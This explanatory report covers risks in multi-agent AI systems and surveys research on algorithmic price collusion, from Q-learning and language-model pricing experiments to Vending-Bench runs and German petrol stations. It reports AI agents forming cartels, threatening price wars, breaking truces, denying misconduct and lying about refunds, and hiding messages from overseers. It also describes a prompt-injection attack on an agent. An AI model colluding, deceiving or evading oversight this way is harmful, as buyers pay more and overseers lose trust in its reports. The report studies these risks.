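# Cascading failures and collusion among AI agents: the arguments and the real-world evidence

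## Why groups of AI agents can fail when each agent works as intended

An AI agent is an AI system that plans, acts through tools, observes the results and plans again, with some independence from the person who uses it. Most current agents run on a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots. The model writes the next step as text, and ordinary software converts that text into a command, an email or a purchase and returns the result to the model. An agent's principal is the person or organisation it acts for. A multi-agent system is two or more agents that can affect what the others do or know, even if they never exchange messages. Two coding assistants that edit the same files form a multi-agent system, and so do two shops' pricing agents that react to each other's prices.

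Research on AI safety has mostly studied whether a single system follows instructions, refuses dangerous requests and resists manipulation. Agents that pass such tests may still cause harm when they interact, by colluding, working against each other or passing on each other's mistakes. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) consulted insurers, online marketplaces, financial firms and startups for *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a study for the Australian government. They found that companies ran many agents but rarely connected them on purpose. The main exception was coding tools, where one agent starts several others and divides the work among them. Elsewhere, agents interacted through shared documents, calendars and codebases, often without anyone having planned it.

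### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a long survey for the Cooperative AI Foundation, classifies failures by the agents' goals and by whether anyone wants them to cooperate. Several later reviews use this classification.

Miscoordination occurs when agents with compatible goals fail to cooperate. In a small experiment in the survey, the researchers further trained one copy of GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model, on American driving rules, under which cars pull to the right for an ambulance, and another on Indian rules, under which they pull to the left. Either rule works if everyone follows it. In simulation, the mixed pair failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 scenes, compared with 2 of 40 for models without the extra training.

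Conflict here means that agents with different goals fail to cooperate and end up with an outcome that could have been better for some of them without being worse for the rest. The survey describes a study in which Piatti and colleagues had 15 language models fish a shared lake, graze a common pasture and manage industrial pollution. Even the best models kept the resource from collapsing in only 54% of cases.

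Collusion is cooperation between agents that harms others or that their principals did not want. It is explicit if the agents communicate about it, and tacit if they only observe and respond to each other's actions. This distinction can be hard to draw with AI agents, because they may hide messages inside ordinary text. Motwani and colleagues found that GPT-4 got such hidden messages past an equally capable overseer 26% of the time.

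Conflict and collusion can arise from exactly the same incentives. Suppose that two sellers offer the same product, and each must choose a high or a low price without knowing what the other will do. Their profits, in invented numbers, are these:

| | B prices high | B prices low |
|---|---|---|
| **A prices high** | A earns 10, B earns 10 | A earns 2, B earns 15 |
| **A prices low** | A earns 15, B earns 2 | A earns 6, B earns 6 |

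If B prices high, A earns 10 by matching and 15 by undercutting. If B prices low, A earns 2 by pricing high and 6 by pricing low. A earns more by pricing low whatever B does, and the same is true for B, so in a single round both price low and earn 6. Each would earn 10 if both priced high, but a seller that raises its price alone drops from 6 to 2.

This outcome is a failure for the sellers, who earn 12 between them when they could have earned 20, but for buyers it is competition working as it should. If the sellers cooperated, the extra 8 would come from customers paying more for the same goods, and some customers would go without. When the sellers compete repeatedly and care enough about later rounds, the threat of a price war can keep both at the high price without any agreement.

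The same table can describe two fishing fleets, A and B, with "price high" standing for a modest catch and "price low" for fishing as hard as possible. The numbers and the reasoning stay the same, but almost everyone else now wants the two to cooperate, and the outcome of 6 each is a disaster. So an observer cannot tell from the payoffs alone whether cooperation between agents is good. *Institutional AI* (2026), a paper on collusion among language models, notes that distinguishing harmful collusion from useful cooperation is still an open problem.

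The distinction also affects whether better models will help. Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to ease as agents get better at communicating and at predicting each other. They are less hopeful about conflict and collusion, because those problems come from the incentives. A more capable pricing agent might just reach 10 each faster.

### Conditions that make failure more likely

The survey also lists seven risk factors that can contribute to any of the three failure modes, largely regardless of the agents' exact goals.

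| Risk factor | What it means | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Information asymmetries | One agent knows something relevant that another does not | A buyer's agent cannot check the condition of a used car, so it turns down a good one |
| Network effects | A small change in one agent or one connection changes the whole network | A developer's update accidentally cuts off a vast number of applications that rely on its model |
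| Selection pressures | Training, competition and users' choices favour some behaviour over other behaviour | Developers keep the agents that beat their rivals, and with them a readiness to harm rivals |
| Destabilising dynamics | Agents keep adapting to one another in a loop | In 2011 two simple pricing bots on Amazon reacted to each other until both were asking $24 million for a biology textbook |
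| Commitment and trust | Agents cannot make promises that others can rely on, or they bind themselves to threats | Two agents would both gain from a trade, but neither will deliver first |
| Emergent agency | A group has abilities or goals that no member has | Several models, each with working safeguards, together complete a task that each alone would refuse |
| Multi-agent security | Connections between agents open new ways to attack them | A malicious instruction copies itself from one agent's messages into the next agent's |

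Hammond and colleagues acknowledge that the factors overlap and that a single episode can involve several. *The AI risk repository* (2024), a database of AI risks, also uses the same three failure modes and seven factors to describe multi-agent risks. Few of the factors are unique to AI, and they were present in used-car markets and price wars long before. Software agents mostly make them more pronounced. Developers can copy agents at will, so networks can grow much larger. Agents also act faster than people can follow, and a general-purpose agent can connect to far more kinds of counterpart than a specialised program could.

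### How a failure spreads

A fault can reach many agents by three routes, and a remedy for one may have no effect on another.

In the most familiar case, one agent relies on another's output. Reid and colleagues describe a contractor who asks a company chatbot for a flight to a conference in Sydney. The chatbot passes the request to a booking agent in plain text but leaves out the departure city and fare class. The booking agent fills the gaps with assumptions that are usually right and buys a business-class seat from the wrong airport, though neither agent broke an instruction. A form with required fields would have prevented the error, because the booking agent would have had to ask for the missing details.

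Small errors have more chances to accumulate in longer chains. In another of their experiments, Hammond and colleagues had GPT-3.5 repeatedly rewrite 100 news articles in different styles, and after each rewrite they asked it ten factual questions per article. Although no one had planted a falsehood, the share of correct answers fell from about 96% at the start to under 60% by the eighth rewrite.

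Shared resources and feedback loops can cause failures even when no agent makes a mistake or passes one on. For example, a team of agents might share one daily allowance of paid calls to an outside service. If each agent uses the service whenever that helps its own task, the allowance could run out by noon and stall every task, including those of the agents that used little. In a feedback loop, the agents' reactions to a change cause further changes. If one energy retailer cuts its price slightly, thousands of customers' agents might switch to it at once. When it raises the price to cope with the demand, they all leave for the next-cheapest supplier, which then does the same. Help Net Security's *When AI agents interact, risk can emerge without warning* reports on a study by the Fraunhofer Institute for Open Communication Systems in Germany that traces such interactions through an imagined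 electricity grid, from household agents up to cross-border trade. No one has measured these scenarios in a running grid, but they show why better messages between agents would not solve the problem. Quotas or enforced pauses might, provided that they bind everybody, because a company that restrains only its own agents leaves more for the others to take.

Agents can also fail together because of a common cause. If many agents run on the same model, an input that defeats one may defeat all of them at once, even if they never communicate. This is called a correlated failure, and cutting every connection between the agents would not prevent it. It matters most where people use several agents to check each other. Suppose two reviewing agents each miss one fault in ten. If their misses are independent, both will miss about one fault in a hundred. If they have exactly the same blind spots, both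 will miss one in ten, so adding the second reviewer catches no more faults.

Real models lie in between. Reid and colleagues cite an evaluation of more than 350 language models by Kim and colleagues. When two models both answered a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. Some of that agreement could be chance, where a question offers only a few wrong answers, but errors shared this often make a majority vote hard to trust. The routes to failure can also combine, because an agent is less likely to catch a fault in another agent's output if both run on the same model.

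### Dealing with strangers' agents

A company that owns every agent in a system can at least inspect them all, and the owners of agents on a marketplace can agree to common rules. Neither is possible on the open internet. Reid and colleagues point out that a company there cannot assume it knows whose agent it is dealing with, what that agent is trying to do, or even whether the other party is an AI.

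If a buyer's agent pays an unknown seller's agent first, the seller can keep the money and send nothing. If the seller ships first, the buyer can refuse to pay. When they trade only once, either side can gain by cheating, much as it can by undercutting in the table above. People still trade with strangers every day because things outside the deal make cheating less profitable. A shop that cheats can lose its reputation because customers remember, and a court or a card company may give them their money back.

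Agents acting for strangers lack most of this unless somebody builds it for them. They first need lasting identities, because otherwise an agent that has cheated can escape its reputation by coming back under a new name. An agent may also run only as long as its task, and unless its developers have given it a lasting record, it will have no information that the same counterpart failed to deliver last week. Even a record of good conduct is not strong evidence about an agent's goals, because an agent can behave well through a series of small deals and then cheat on a large one.

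When an agent makes an unauthorized deal, its principal may also have little recourse. Reid and colleagues describe a hypothetical purchasing agent with authority to spend $20,000 on servers. Partway through the negotiation, its principal notices that the limit should have been $10,000 and corrects it, but the agent checked its authority only at the start and closes the deal above the new limit. The seller then acts on the commitment. The buyer can only turn to the marketplace's dispute process, which runs at human speed, and on the open internet there may be no such process. Nobody can dismiss the agent or deter it with the threat of a lawsuit, although its principal may still have something to lose.

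Engineers could address these weaknesses by building identity registries, tamper-evident logs and cooling-off periods, and software might even end up with better safeguards than people have. Hammond and colleagues discuss agents that let others inspect their code before a deal, or that reveal private information only on agreed conditions. Most of these ideas remain theoretical. Some could also aid collusion, because the identity and memory that would help honest traders recognise a cheat would also help a cartel recognise and punish a seller that undercuts it.

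### Safe parts and unsafe wholes

Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025) state the central claim in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*: "A collection of safe agents does not guarantee a safe collection of agents." They are writing about agents with a single owner, so the claim does not depend on strangers or hostile parties.

It is logically possible for a group of agents to fail even when each one works as intended. For example, one agent might be able to open the payroll file but not send anything outside the company, while another can email anyone but cannot open the file. Neither can leak the salaries alone, but together they can if the first is able to pass text to the second. *Safety is Non-Compositional* (2026) proves the general result for cases like this, where a forbidden capability requires two others at once. Its counterexample to the idea that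 safe agents remain safe when combined needs only three capabilities and one such joint requirement, and the paper calls it intentionally minimal. The problem cannot arise if each capability leads to the next on its own, because an agent with any capability in the chain could then reach the forbidden one by itself.

*Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) proves that two agents can each be safe on every possible input and still form an unsafe system. The payroll leak therefore doesn't imply that the emailing agent was unsafe by itself, even if a safe agent must stay safe whatever another agent sends it. The paper also makes this result less mysterious by treating the whole system as one bigger agent, to which its earlier results about single agents apply. Anyone who tested the two payroll agents while they were connected would have a fair chance of finding the leak.

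These proofs show that safe agents are not guaranteed to form a safe group, but they do not show how often such groups go wrong, or how badly. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) goes further, claiming that tests of single agents cannot predict collusion, cascading failures or leaks between agents. That seems too strong, because a single-agent test can include a forged message from a supposed colleague, and such a test could predict a good deal. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) more defensibly recommends that those who deploy agents together test for behaviour that emerges between them, even if each agent has already passed tests on its own.

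The claim could prove wrong or overstated as a practical worry. It would be much weaker if tests of single agents predicted how groups behave. It would also be weaker if most group failures came from faults that one agent already shows when alone, because then the remedy would be better agents. Reid and colleagues (in the 2026 study) accept that many of the failures they examine spread or amplify a single agent's error, and that more reliable agents would mean fewer cascades. The missing guarantee would also matter little if connected agents worked for years in ordinary use and did no more damage than the same agents do separately. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *New Report*, which announced the Hammond survey in February 2025, said that most of the dynamics it describes had not yet emerged.

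### Kinds of evidence and two senses of scale

Four kinds of evidence bear on this question, and they carry unequal weight. One is simulation, which places agents in an artificial setting with no effects outside it, such as the shared fishing lake. Researchers can repeat a simulation and change one condition at a time to isolate a cause, but they give up realism. Reid and colleagues warn of a wide gap between what developers evaluate before deployment and what happens afterwards. They say researchers simplify to keep the cost down, because the possible states of a system multiply with every added agent and identical starting points can lead to different results.

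In a live test, researchers give agents real tools or services. For instance, the security firm Zenity Labs used planted instructions to make an agent built on OpenClaw, a popular open-source program, accept and answer messages from an attacker's Telegram bot. This shows that a failure is possible with working software, though the researchers chose the target and set up the attack.

An incident is an unplanned event in which agents had effects outside the bounds set for them. Incidents prove that the harm can occur, but recorded incidents are a skewed sample, because public databases include only harms that have become public and companies have reason to keep quiet about the rest.

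Field evidence comes from measuring a market or system in ordinary use. The best-known example is a study by Assad and colleagues of profit margins at German petrol stations before and after pricing software spread. The setting was real, but causation is harder to establish because the researchers could not assign the software to stations at random and had to infer its effect by comparison. The software was also much simpler than today's agents.

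"Scale", finally, can mean the number of agents or the extent of the harm, and one can be large while the other is small. Hammond and colleagues describe work by Gu and colleagues showing that one doctored image could spread harmful instructions through a simulated network of up to a million agents, though no one outside the simulation was harmed. Two petrol stations with pricing software, by contrast, can overcharge every driver who has nowhere else to fill up. An incident counts as large-scale if it harms many people or organisations, however many agents caused it.

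## Price collusion in experiments with learning algorithms and language models

Buyers pay more whether sellers collude explicitly or tacitly, but competition law usually forbids explicit agreements and mostly tolerates high prices that each seller chose alone. Economists were asking whether pricing programs could reach such prices by themselves well before anyone built an agent on a language model. Their experiments and the newer ones with language models are all simulations, whereas the evidence from petrol stations and rented homes comes from real markets.

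The phrase "algorithmic collusion" covers three findings that do not always occur together: prices above the competitive level, a strategy of punishing undercutting that gives each seller a reason to keep its price up, and an explicit agreement between sellers. A badly designed program can charge too much by mistake, and sellers can agree on a price and then undercut it. Many researchers use the phrase for the first finding alone. *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) uses a deliberately broad definition from Abada and colleagues, which includes any prices above the competitive level that learning algorithms produce without human design.

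### When a high price can last

Suppose the two sellers in the previous section's table compete over many rounds without knowing which is the last, and both price high until either one undercuts, then price low forever. A seller that undercuts earns 15 instead of 10 in that round, a gain of 5, but earns 6 instead of 10 in every later round, a loss of 4 each time.

Whether the gain outweighs the losses depends on how much the seller values later profit. Economists measure this with the discount factor, δ, a number between 0 and 1 that gives the present worth of one unit of profit due next round. It is low if the seller is impatient or if the market might close before the next round. A steady profit of C per round is worth C + δC + δ²C and so on, which adds up to C/(1 − δ). Let D be the profit from undercutting and N the competitive profit. Keeping the price high is at least as good as undercutting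 if

C/(1 − δ) ≥ D + δN/(1 − δ).

Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ and rearranging gives

δ ≥ (D − C)/(D − N).

With the numbers in the table, the threshold is (15 − 10)/(15 − 6), or about 0.56.

More sellers make the condition harder to meet. If n identical sellers share the customers evenly and the cheapest one can serve them all, a seller that undercuts by a cent earns almost n times its usual profit, while all-out competition reduces everyone's profit to about zero. The threshold is then (n − 1)/n, which is 0.5 for two sellers, 0.67 for three and 0.875 for eight.

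These thresholds are fairly easy to meet in practice. At an interest rate of 10% a year, a seller that sets prices daily has a discount factor of about 0.9997. The more important requirements are that the sellers notice a price cut quickly and don't know which round is the last. If they know, both cut prices in the last round because nobody can punish them afterwards. They then have nothing to lose by cutting in the round before, and so on back to the first round.

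Even when the condition holds, sellers may never reach the high price, because pricing low in every round is also stable, just as it is in a single round. Theory allows both outcomes, so researchers ran experiments to see which one pricing programs reach.

### Sellers that learn by trial and error

Most later work builds on *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* by Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020). They simulated two sellers that set prices with Q-learning, a method of learning by trial and error from the 1980s. Each seller keeps a large table of estimates. There is one row for every situation, meaning every pair of prices that the two sellers could have charged in the last round, and one column for every price it could charge now. With 15 possible prices, the table has 225 rows and 15 columns. Each entry estimates the total discounted profit that will follow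 from charging that price in that situation. A round then goes as follows:

1. The seller finds the row for last round's prices and usually picks the price with the highest estimate. Sometimes it picks a price at random instead, to explore. It explores less and less as time passes.
2. Both sellers charge their prices, and each receives its profit.
3. The seller corrects the one estimate it has just tried. It adds its profit to the discounted value of the best entry in the new row, and moves the old estimate a small step towards that sum.

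Suppose the old estimate is 100, the profit is 10, the best entry in the new row is 120 and the discount factor is 0.95. The sum is 10 + 0.95 × 120 = 124. If the estimate moves a tenth of the way from 100 to 124, the new estimate is 102.4. The procedure doesn't refer to cooperation, and the program has no model of its rival.

To compare results across markets, Calvano and colleagues used a profit-gain index. The index is the average profit the sellers reach minus the competitive profit, divided by the monopoly profit minus the competitive profit. Zero means full competition, and 1 means the sellers earn as much as a single owner of both firms would. In the table above, sellers that average 9 a round would score (9 − 6)/(10 − 6), or 0.75. The Q-learning sellers mostly ended up between 0.7 and 0.9.

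The researchers then tested whether a strategy was keeping prices high. After training, they forced one seller to undercut its rival for a single round. The rival lowered its own price in the next round, and over several rounds both prices climbed back to roughly their earlier level. In most cases the seller that undercut lost more from this response than it had gained from the cut. A program that had merely got stuck at a high price would not have responded. Calvano and colleagues therefore showed that the sellers had learned to punish price cuts as well as to charge high prices, although they had no means of making an agreement.

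Critics doubted that this could happen outside a laboratory. Training took hundreds of thousands of rounds, and at one price change a day, 400,000 rounds would take more than a thousand years. A company could train its program in a simulated market first, but the program would then face a rival it had never trained against. Eschenbaum, Mellgren and Zahn tested this in *Robust Algorithmic Collusion* (2022) and found that collusion consistently broke down when sellers faced new opponents, because each had learned to collude with one particular partner. Collusion did carry over when the researchers restricted the sellers to simpler strategies, so whether it survives a new opponent may depend on how flexible the programs are.

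A deeper objection is that some of these programs charge high prices because they have failed to learn. A Q-learning seller updates only its estimate for the price it has just charged, so if it stops exploring too early, it may never find out that undercutting is profitable. Asker, Fershtman and Pakes showed that just programming in the fact that demand falls as prices rise can change the outcome substantially. The forced price cut is the best reply to this objection, because it reveals a reaction that would help keep prices high. Calvano and colleagues also found that most of the extra profit disappeared when they set the sellers to give little weight to future profits, as the repeated-game condition predicts. However, the forced price cut supports a punishment strategy only in the programs that react this way.

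Simulated financial markets show that both explanations can be right. In *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, Dou, Goldstein and Ji replaced the well-informed speculators in a stock market model with Q-learning traders, which earned more than competitive profits without communicating. In some market conditions, the traders avoided trading aggressively because a suspicious price movement would set off a spell of aggressive trading by the others, similar to a price war. In noisier markets, they avoided it without any threat or strategy, because a few unlucky losses had left them with low estimates of the profit from aggressive trading and they did not try it again. The two cases could not have been told apart from profits alone.

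### Language models that set prices without communicating

Language models are already trained, so the objection about training time does not apply to them. Fish and colleagues reused Calvano and colleagues' market, with the same demand formula and costs, but replaced the Q-learning programs with language models. Two agents set prices for 300 rounds. Each round, an agent received its production cost, an upper limit on sensible prices, and up to 100 rounds of history showing both sellers' prices and its own sales and profits. It also received its notes from the previous round, because the model kept no memory between calls. It then explained its reasoning, wrote new notes and set a price.

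The instructions told the agent to maximise long-run profit. They did not mention collusion or retaliation, or that the rival was a computer program. The agents could not exchange messages.

The researchers compared two versions of the instructions, using GPT-4 in 21 runs of each. The first, P1, told the agent to explore different strategies but not to do anything that undermined profitability. The second, P2, invited risky or aggressive experiments and added that pricing below the competitor usually leads to more sales. With a production cost of 1, the competitive price in this market is 1.47, and a monopolist that owned both firms would charge 1.92. Under P2 the agents averaged about 1.69 towards the end of a run. Under P1 prices were substantially higher, in some runs above the monopoly price, and total profits came close to the monopoly level. The P1 agents had not overlooked the effect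 of a low price, since they consistently answered, when asked, that undercutting usually sells more.

A shopkeeper could easily write either set of instructions without thinking of collusion. Asking the model would not help much, because when Fish and colleagues asked ChatGPT whether it would lead a seller into a cartel, it answered no. Several honest shopkeepers could therefore end up with collusive prices, and an investigator who searched their records would find no agreement or intent.

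High prices are the firmest result of this experiment, while the evidence for a punishment strategy is more indirect. Fish and colleagues searched the agents' notes and found that only 239 of 88,419 sentences mentioned a price war. Of those, 221 were closer in meaning to avoiding one than to starting one. To test whether such sentences affected prices, the researchers returned the runs to an early round, replaced the agent's notes with a warning against price wars, and had it choose a price again. Over 3,024 trials, this raised the price by 0.039 on average. Sentences that recommended undercutting lowered it by almost the same amount. The notes therefore influenced prices, but the effect was less than a tenth of the gap between the competitive and monopoly prices, and the procedure also erased the agent's other notes.

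Next they measured how the agents reacted to each other during ordinary play. When a rival's price was 10 cents lower, a P1 agent's price in the next round was about 1 cent lower on average, and a P2 agent's was about a fifth of a cent lower. Agents also tended to stay near their own previous price, so a P1 agent's reaction to a rival's lasting cut of 10 cents would build up to around 2 cents.

A reaction of this size is consistent with punishment, but it seems too weak to deter undercutting. Under the experiment's demand formula, two sellers that both charge 1.80 earn about 32.7 each per round. If one dropped to 1.70 and the other only to 1.78, the first would earn about 34.5 per round for as long as those prices held. The average may include harsher reactions to larger cuts, and the agents may have expected a harsher response than they would have met. Forcing one agent to cut its price,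 as Calvano and colleagues did, would resolve more of this uncertainty than notes and averages can.

Another result fits poorly with a calculated threat. In 2025 Fish and colleagues rewrote P2 to tell the agents to prefer earlier profit to later profit. According to the repeated-game condition, less patient sellers should find it harder to keep prices up. But the average price barely changed, from 1.689 to 1.685, and the agents' notes mentioned price wars more often than before. The new wording did not specify how impatient to be, so the agents may still have been patient enough to meet the condition. Or the models may simply have reproduced the advice against price wars that is common in business writing, without weighing one round against the next. Fish and colleagues leave open what in the training causes the behaviour.

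The researchers also paired a P1 agent with a P2 agent. Both charged more than the competitive price, but the P2 agent earned more than its rival. Companies that compare results might therefore move towards instructions like P2. That would lower prices somewhat, but not to the competitive level, since two P2 agents also kept prices well above it.

### Do the results hold for newer models?

The same team repeated the P1 experiment in February 2026 with GPT-5.2, a model released two years after the original runs. The agents charged 1.79 on average and earned 27.19 per round, compared with 22.29 under competition and 33.75 under monopoly. That gives a profit-gain index of about 0.43. GPT-5.2 still kept prices up, but it captured much less of the possible gain than GPT-4 had with the same instructions. The team's 2025 follow-up study found the same tendency, to varying degrees, in Anthropic's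 Claude models and Google's Gemini models.

These reruns keep the basic market fixed, and the effect is less reliable when the setting changes. In another experiment, Fish and colleagues had two GPT-4 agents bid against each other repeatedly for an item worth the same to both. The higher bidder won and paid its own bid. Competition should push both bids up to the item's full value and leave no profit. When the instructions included a sentence saying that lower bids bring higher profits, the agents bid collusively and kept about 11.5% of the item's value on average. When that sentence was replaced with one saying that higher bids win more auctions, they kept 0.6%.

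This sensitivity makes any single figure for "the collusion rate of language models" almost meaningless. It also means that whoever writes the instructions may be able to reduce collusion by testing several versions and choosing one that leads the models to compete. But sellers have little reason to do this if competing earns them less.

### Price floors agreed in messages

Fish and colleagues deliberately let their agents communicate only through prices. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (August 2026) describes an experiment in which the company also let agents communicate privately. Between three and eight agents played a Bertrand pricing game, economists' standard model of sellers that compete by setting prices. Each agent had the same wholesale cost and was to maximise its own profit. With a private channel, the agents began to collude almost immediately,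 and by round 3 they had explicitly agreed on price floors. In the first round, one agent wrote that "a price war just burns everyone's margin" and offered to coordinate who would serve which part of the market.

These messages are direct evidence of an agreement. The agents wrote down the terms, so Anthropic did not need to search the price data for hidden threats. There were eight sellers, and eight need far more patience than two to sustain a high price. Among people, it is also harder for eight to reach an agreement, but software agents can exchange eight messages as easily as two.

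When Anthropic removed all direct communication, the agents used a public list of offers to match each other's prices to the penny. Anthropic counts this as collusion too, but matching is weaker evidence than a written price floor. Sellers with the same costs would also charge the same price under strong competition, in this case barely above the wholesale price of 10. Collusion can be distinguished from competition here by how far prices are above 10. Testing whether the agents punish undercutting would require forcing one of them to cut its price.

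Anthropic's explanation is that agents built on the same model tend to make the same choices, which can remove the rivalry between them. This would be another way for agents to reach high prices, one that requires neither a threat nor an agreement. It is unreliable, because similarity can also make agents all stop cooperating at once, as they did in another of Anthropic's games.

An undated post on the forum LessWrong, *An inquiry into emergent collusion in Large Language Models*, reports explicit agreements across a wider range of models. Three buyers and three sellers, all language models, traded in a simulated auction for eight rounds. They submitted sealed offers, and each trade took place at the midpoint between the buyer's bid and the seller's asking price. Each agent was told to maximise its profit. The agents could message each other, but the instructions did not suggest any use for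 the messages and allowed agents to stay silent.

Sellers proposed minimum prices, urged each other not to undercut, and in some games took turns winning the best trade. In one run, DeepSeek's R1 model proposed a floor of 110 dollars in the first round. OpenAI's o3 model used the records of each game to score the illegality of every agent's conduct from 0 to 10. The share of games with a score of at least 7 ranged from 19% for Grok 3 Beta to 75% for Grok 4, with 39% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 36% for Claude Opus 4.

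The percentages are less reliable evidence than the messages. The judge was one of the 13 models tested, and it scored how bad the conduct looked, not how much more the buyers paid. The instructions may also have encouraged the agent to take a narrow view of its job, since they described it as purely an execution algorithm and left risk checks to another system.

Some of the behaviour that o3 condemned may not have been collusion between competitors. In games where sellers could not write to each other, they arranged prices with individual buyers instead. In one game, Claude Opus 4 told a buyer that it would ask 40 if the buyer bid 64, so that they would trade at the midpoint of 52. Buyers and sellers normally agree on prices with each other. This arrangement might still be unfair to other traders, because a very low ask and a very high bid could get the pair matched ahead of them without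 changing the midpoint, but that would be exploiting the auction's matching rule rather than forming a cartel.

### Cartels and broken truces in Vending-Bench Arena

Agents in both experiments reached agreements easily, and a longer simulation shows more of what happens afterwards. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents in simulated businesses, runs Vending-Bench Arena, in which each agent manages a vending machine at the same location as its competitors. The agents buy stock, set prices and deal with customers. They can also trade with each other, write to each other and use a tool to report unfair behaviour. Customers almost always choose the cheapest product, so agents have a strong incentive to undercut each other. Futurism reported that Claude Opus 4.6 formed a cartel there that raised the price of bottled water to $3. The model also steered its competitors towards expensive suppliers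 and later denied it.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, a report on the model's pre-release tests, suggests one cause of such behaviour. Anthropic had trained the previous model, Opus 4.7, in business skills and in resisting hostile agents. It found that this training had inadvertently contributed to dishonesty and other misconduct, and removed it for Opus 4.8. On Vending-Bench 2, the version in which an agent runs a business without rival agents, Andon Labs then found no clear instances of the misconduct that earlier models had shown. The new model was also worse at business, because it fell for scams more often and negotiated poorer deals.

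According to Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026), Opus 4.8 no longer lied about refunds or used its control of supplies to dictate a rival's prices, but it still joined price cartels, though less often than its predecessors. In one case it considered whether somebody might report it for collusion, decided that the simulation's rules allowed the arrangement, and raised its main drink prices by about 34%. It also threatened rivals with a price war if they did not return to the agreed price. Anderson of the Cooperative AI Foundation therefore overstates the change in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* by writing that a set of behaviours that included illegal cartels disappeared when Anthropic removed the training.

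That example contains all three elements: an agreement, higher prices and a threat to punish undercutting. The same model also set high prices without an agreement or a threat. In some runs it priced a Coke well above its competitors' and did not lower the price even when sales stopped, giving "premium positioning" as the reason. The agent was losing money to its rivals, but a measure based only on price would have counted this as successful collusion.

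The comparison between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 cannot show how much the business training contributed, because Anthropic may have changed other things between the two models. A cleaner test would compare two copies of one model trained identically except for the business exercises. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026), published twelve days later, described the next Claude model as a step back towards the earlier ones.

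Opus 4.8 often wrote that it was in a simulation, which further limits what the results imply for real shops, because a model may fix prices more readily when it treats its customers as imaginary. But Andon Labs found that when Opus 4.8 did turn down a price-fixing scheme, its written reasoning usually mentioned possible penalties, whereas the older Claude Sonnet 4.5 had mentioned ethics. An agent that behaves well only because it expects a penalty could behave differently where nobody is checking.

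Later runs also show that price agreements can be fragile. A TechCrunch account quoted by Reece (2026) describes a contest between OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. All three paid $1.50 a bottle for drinks. Sol proposed a minimum selling price of $2.15, and once the others had agreed, it cut its own price to $2.14. This reduced its margin from 65 cents to 64 but gave it the chance to take nearly all the customers. If the three had been sharing sales equally, taking nearly all the customers would have almost tripled Sol's profit until the others reacted.

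Sol's agreement did not hold because there was no effective punishment for breaking it. The buyers gained only a cent at first, because even the cheater's price was far above cost. They would gain more if the betrayal led to a price war. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that Opus 5 proposed or joined several pricing schemes and broke 11 truces across all its runs, compared with two for the GPT model and one for Kimi. At one point Opus 5 recognised that price-fixing could violate the Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels, but it later proposed price floors and a plan to divide the products among the sellers.

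## Pricing software in real markets: petrol, rents, hotels and restaurants

The best evidence on pricing software outside simulations comes from German petrol stations. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, studied how stations' margins (the gap between pump and wholesale prices) changed after such software became widely available there in 2017. Margins rose only at stations with local competitors. In places with two or three stations, they rose only if every station had adopted the software. This suggests that the software weakened competition, although the researchers knew of no direct evidence of anticompetitive conduct by any petrol brand or software supplier.

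American lawsuits over rents, hotel rooms and restaurant meals concern a different route to high prices, in which competitors give confidential data to one supplier and follow its advice.

### Finding the software at German petrol stations

Since August 2013, German petrol stations have had to report every price change in real time to a federal office, which passes the prices on to comparison apps and car navigation systems. The government wanted to help drivers find cheap petrol, but the same data lets a station's software track every rival's prices. Clark and Ershov (2023), who co-wrote the study, point out in their summary of the version accepted by the *Journal of Political Economy* that this can also help sellers keep prices high.

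No public record showed which stations had bought the software, or when. The researchers inferred it from four aspects of each station's pricing: how often it changed its price in a day, how fast it reacted to rivals, and how strongly it responded to crude oil prices and to local weather. For each aspect, they used a statistical test to find the week in which the station's behaviour changed most sharply. A single change could have many causes, so they counted a station as an adopter only if at least two of the four changed within four weeks. About 20% of stations qualified, most of them in the summer of 2017, when suppliers' advertising suggests the software became widely available.

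The method finds stations that began to price as if they used software. Two managers who started to watch each other closely might also change prices more often and react faster, so the method could count them as adopters. That is unlikely to explain most cases, since so many stations changed in the same summer.

Adopters may also have differed from other stations from the start. A good manager might buy the software and earn a higher margin for unrelated reasons. To deal with this self-selection, the researchers used an instrumental variable, a factor that makes adoption more likely but should not affect a station's margin in any other way. They chose the adoption decision of the brand's head office, which can subsidise the software or train staff to use it. That decision should not depend on how good any one station's manager is. Head offices' decisions were not public either, so the researchers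 used the share of a brand's stations that had adopted as a proxy.

This works only if the brands did nothing else at the same time that raised margins. But they have their own pricing policies, and Shell had introduced price matching in 2015. In a January 2021 working paper, Assad, Clark and colleagues therefore also tried broadband coverage as an instrument, because most of the software runs in the cloud and needs a good connection. The results were similar, though somewhat larger.

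The estimates changed as the researchers revised the study:

| | Working paper, January 2021 | Version accepted for publication |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour used to infer adoption | Number of price changes, size of changes, speed of reaction to rivals | Number of price changes, speed of reaction to rivals, response to oil prices, response to weather |
| Stations counted as adopters | About 30% | About 20% |
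| Average rise in margins after adoption | About 9% | About 15% |
| Rise where all stations adopted, compared with none | About 38%, in places with two stations | Almost 40%, in places with two or three stations |

In an earlier working paper, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2020) had estimated the rise at 28% in markets with two stations where both adopted the software. The estimates all show an increase, but they vary enough that no single percentage deserves much weight.

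### Why the number of adopters matters

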